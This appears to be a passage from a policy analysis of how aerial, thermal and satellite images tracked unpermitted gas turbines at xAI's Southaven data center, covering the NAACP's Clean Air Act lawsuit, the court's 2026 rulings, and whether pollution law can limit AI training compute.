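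The early counts below come from the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) and a later brief. The count of 59 comes from Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, and the last count comes from Nguyen's *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (2026).

| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 3 | Emails from xAI's consultant to the state |
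| 31 October 2025 | 18 | Aerial photograph and the same emails |
| 3 January 2026 | At least 27 | Aerial photographs |
| 14 April 2026 | 33 | Satellite photograph |
| July 2026 | 59 | Press report |
| 31 July 2026 | 69 | xAI's agreement with the state |

The emails make it possible to check the outside evidence against the company's own account, which is rarely possible with AI sites. The consultant had reported 18 turbines, and the photograph of 31 October shows the same number.

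They agree less well on how many were running. A thermal image from the same day shows at least nine turbines running, which together make up less than half of the plant's capacity. Five days later, the consultant told the state that all 17 turbines of the two main types, out of 18 in total, were operating with their pollution controls. He may have meant only that the controls worked whenever the turbines ran. Either way, an analyst who treated the image as typical could have badly underestimated the plant's output.

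Even counting turbines from above can be difficult. The complaint reported "at least" 27 in a satellite image from 7 April 2026, while the brief reported 33 in an image taken a week later. If xAI added the extra six in March, as SELC's timeline says, the first count was probably too low.

Turbines are nonetheless a good proxy for a site's power supply, because each model has a published output and some have a recognizable shape. In the thermal image, the smaller SMT-130s have round exhaust stacks and the larger TM2500s have rectangular ones. The NAACP added up the models' outputs and got 495 MW for the first 27 turbines. If the peak PUE at Colossus 2 was 1.4, those turbines could have supported about 354 MW of computing equipment. Epoch AI's researchers had seen 350 MW of cooling at the site when Elon Musk claimed a gigawatt. The match may be partly luck, since plants often have spare turbines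 and the site may have had other power. Still, two separate proxies that give similar sizes are better evidence than either alone.

### Who needed the pictures

Mississippi's regulator had known about the plan for the turbines since July 2025, and the consultant kept it informed as the number grew, so it did not need anyone to find them. The public knew much less. According to SELC, the first public sign that turbines were running in Southaven was a series of noise complaints from neighbors that November.

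The dispute was therefore over what the law required. Mississippi's plan for enforcing the Clean Air Act exempts mobile sources but doesn't define them. In January 2026, the EPA revised its standards for gas turbines and wrote that it had historically regulated even portable ones as stationary sources. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) explains that the federal standard treats a turbine as stationary if it doesn't propel itself while operating, even when it sits on a vehicle. An SMT-130 is almost 30 metres long and weighs more than 90 tonnes.

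Nearly two weeks after the EPA's statement, the news outlet Floodlight filmed the turbines with a thermal camera on a drone. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* uses the footage to show that unpermitted turbines were still running. Mississippi did not change its position.

The regulator knew the facts and saw no violation, which in many countries, and for most subjects, would have ended the matter. But the Clean Air Act lets private citizens enforce some of its rules. The NAACP gave notice in February 2026 and sued xAI and MZX Tech on 14 April. It alleges that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. A plant that can emit 250 tons a year needs a federal permit before construction begins. In May, the NAACP asked the court for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines while the case continues.

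### What the court has decided

In June 2026, the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It called the data center "a matter of paramount national security", according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that the government also said the US military had used a version of xAI's Grok model in operations in Iran.

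The Justice Department argued that permitting was up to Mississippi and that the state had decided xAI didn't need a permit. Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*, report that the EPA's administrator backed the department's request, even though his agency had said in January that it regulated portable turbines as stationary ones.

On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but ruled that the Clean Air Act gives it no right to dismiss a citizen's suit on its own. She did not consider its national security concerns relevant. On 30 October, she refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* quotes her conclusions that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan, that the NAACP may sue, and that such suits are constitutional.

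These are rulings on the law. At this stage a judge generally assumes that the facts in a complaint are true, so the number of turbines and the amount they emit remain allegations, which xAI can still contest. The ruling on mobile sources removes xAI's main defense unless a higher court reverses it, but the judge has not found xAI liable.

The judge has not ordered the turbines off. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*, a report from November, describes the NAACP's request for an injunction as still pending after more than five months. Setty (2026), in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, reports that the government asked for permission to appeal on 30 November. Mississippi's regulator says the ruling does not bind it because it is not a party to the case.

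### Turbines that are leaving slowly

xAI has agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027. By the end of August 2026 it said it had switched off 11, as Bennett (2026), in *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*, reports. Mississippi then let some of the others run for five months beyond the 12-month limit on which its own exemption depended, because the permanent turbines were late.

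It is hard to say how much of this xAI would have done anyway. MZX Tech had applied for a permit for a different, permanent set of turbines in August 2025, months before the NAACP threatened to sue, so xAI would probably have removed the temporary ones without a lawsuit. While the suit was pending, xAI more than doubled the number of temporary turbines. The photographs and the lawsuit put pressure on xAI and led to a ruling that could restrain other companies, but they have not yet forced a shutdown at Southaven.

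They got even this far under unusually favorable conditions. Everyone knew where the turbines were and who ran them, and a plane or drone could legally fly close by. The images also bore directly on the alleged violation, whereas breaking a limit on AI training leaves no comparable visible sign. An image of a working turbine, together with proof that its owner has no permit, is most of the evidence needed to show a violation. Images can even help check the pollution controls, because the equipment that removes nitrogen oxides includes a large, boxy exhaust duct.

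The NAACP also had to show that the turbines had harmed someone, and it could point to members who live less than a mile away and breathe the exhaust. A training run doesn't harm its neighbors in a way that a court could easily trace, even if the finished model turns out to be dangerous. It would therefore be hard to establish who could sue under a law that let citizens enforce a limit on training.

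A second dispute at Southaven suggests how a regulator responds when it agrees that there is a violation. According to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*, the state learned at a meeting on 15 July 2026 that MZX Tech had begun work on land for which it was still seeking permits. Inspectors confirmed this the next day. In August, the state sent two notices of violation, each carrying a penalty of up to $25,000 a day.

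Construction on part of that land appears to have started around the beginning of the year, and the work affected about 30 acres (12 hectares), or about 1,200 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. The regulator could probably have noticed the bare ground months earlier if anyone had been checking, and unlike with the turbines, it would have wanted to know.

### Limiting power to limit computing

A supporter of outside monitoring might reply that a law that takes away a data center's power also limits its computing. This is partly right for the unpermitted turbines at Southaven. The first 27 could support 354 MW of IT power, enough for about 169,000 Blackwell chips. At 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP every three and a half days. If a court had ordered the turbines shut off in early 2026 and xAI had no replacement for them, the company would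 have lost a great deal of computing.

A fine would probably have had much less effect. The Clean Air Act allows fines of up to $124,426 for each day of violation. At the chip price and lifespan assumed for Abilene, leaving 169,000 chips idle would waste about $3.5 million a day. Unless the court counted many separate violations, a company in xAI's position would lose less money by paying the fine and keeping the chips running.

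Even under a shutdown order, the operator would choose which uses of the chips to cut, and could stop serving customers to protect a training run. With half the power, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would still finish, but it would take a week instead of three and a half days.

The larger problem is that air permits limit pollution, which a company can reduce without giving up any chips. In March 2026, Mississippi gave MZX Tech a permit for 41 permanent turbines totalling 1.2 gigawatts. According to the company's modelling, which the NAACP cites in its brief, they would emit almost 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. They would supply 2.4 times as much power as the first 27 turbines and emit about a quarter of the nitrogen oxides that the NAACP attributes to those 27. If the NAACP won everything it asked for, Southaven's air would be cleaner, but xAI could still expand.

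xAI could also get around a limit on turbines by drawing power from the grid. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, reports that the regional utility has connected the site. Musk says the connection will provide almost a gigawatt of additional power, though the utility has not confirmed the amount or said how much is available immediately. If he is right, most of the chips would still have power with every turbine switched off.

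Pollution law can restrict computing only where a data center depends on its own generators and they lack a required permit, and only until the operator gets the permit or another power supply. Even a temporary restriction can matter in a race between developers. A report from Oak Ridge, a US national laboratory, puts the wait for some large gas turbines at more than five years, according to The Vanguard USA, so a company that lost its temporary turbines might not be able to buy permanent ones soon. But someone would have to act before the operator got a permit or another supply, and at Southaven more than a year has passed since the first turbines arrived.

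SpaceX seems to be seeking permission in advance for its next large project. In November 2026, it applied for a Texas air permit for about 4.3 gigawatts of fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas without burning it. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Plans 4.3GW Texas AI Data Centre Powered by Bloom Fuel Cells* reports that, according to the application, the site would train an AI model for a planned network of data centers in orbit. The regulator therefore knows what the site is for, but the permit concerns air pollution, and the training needs no permission.
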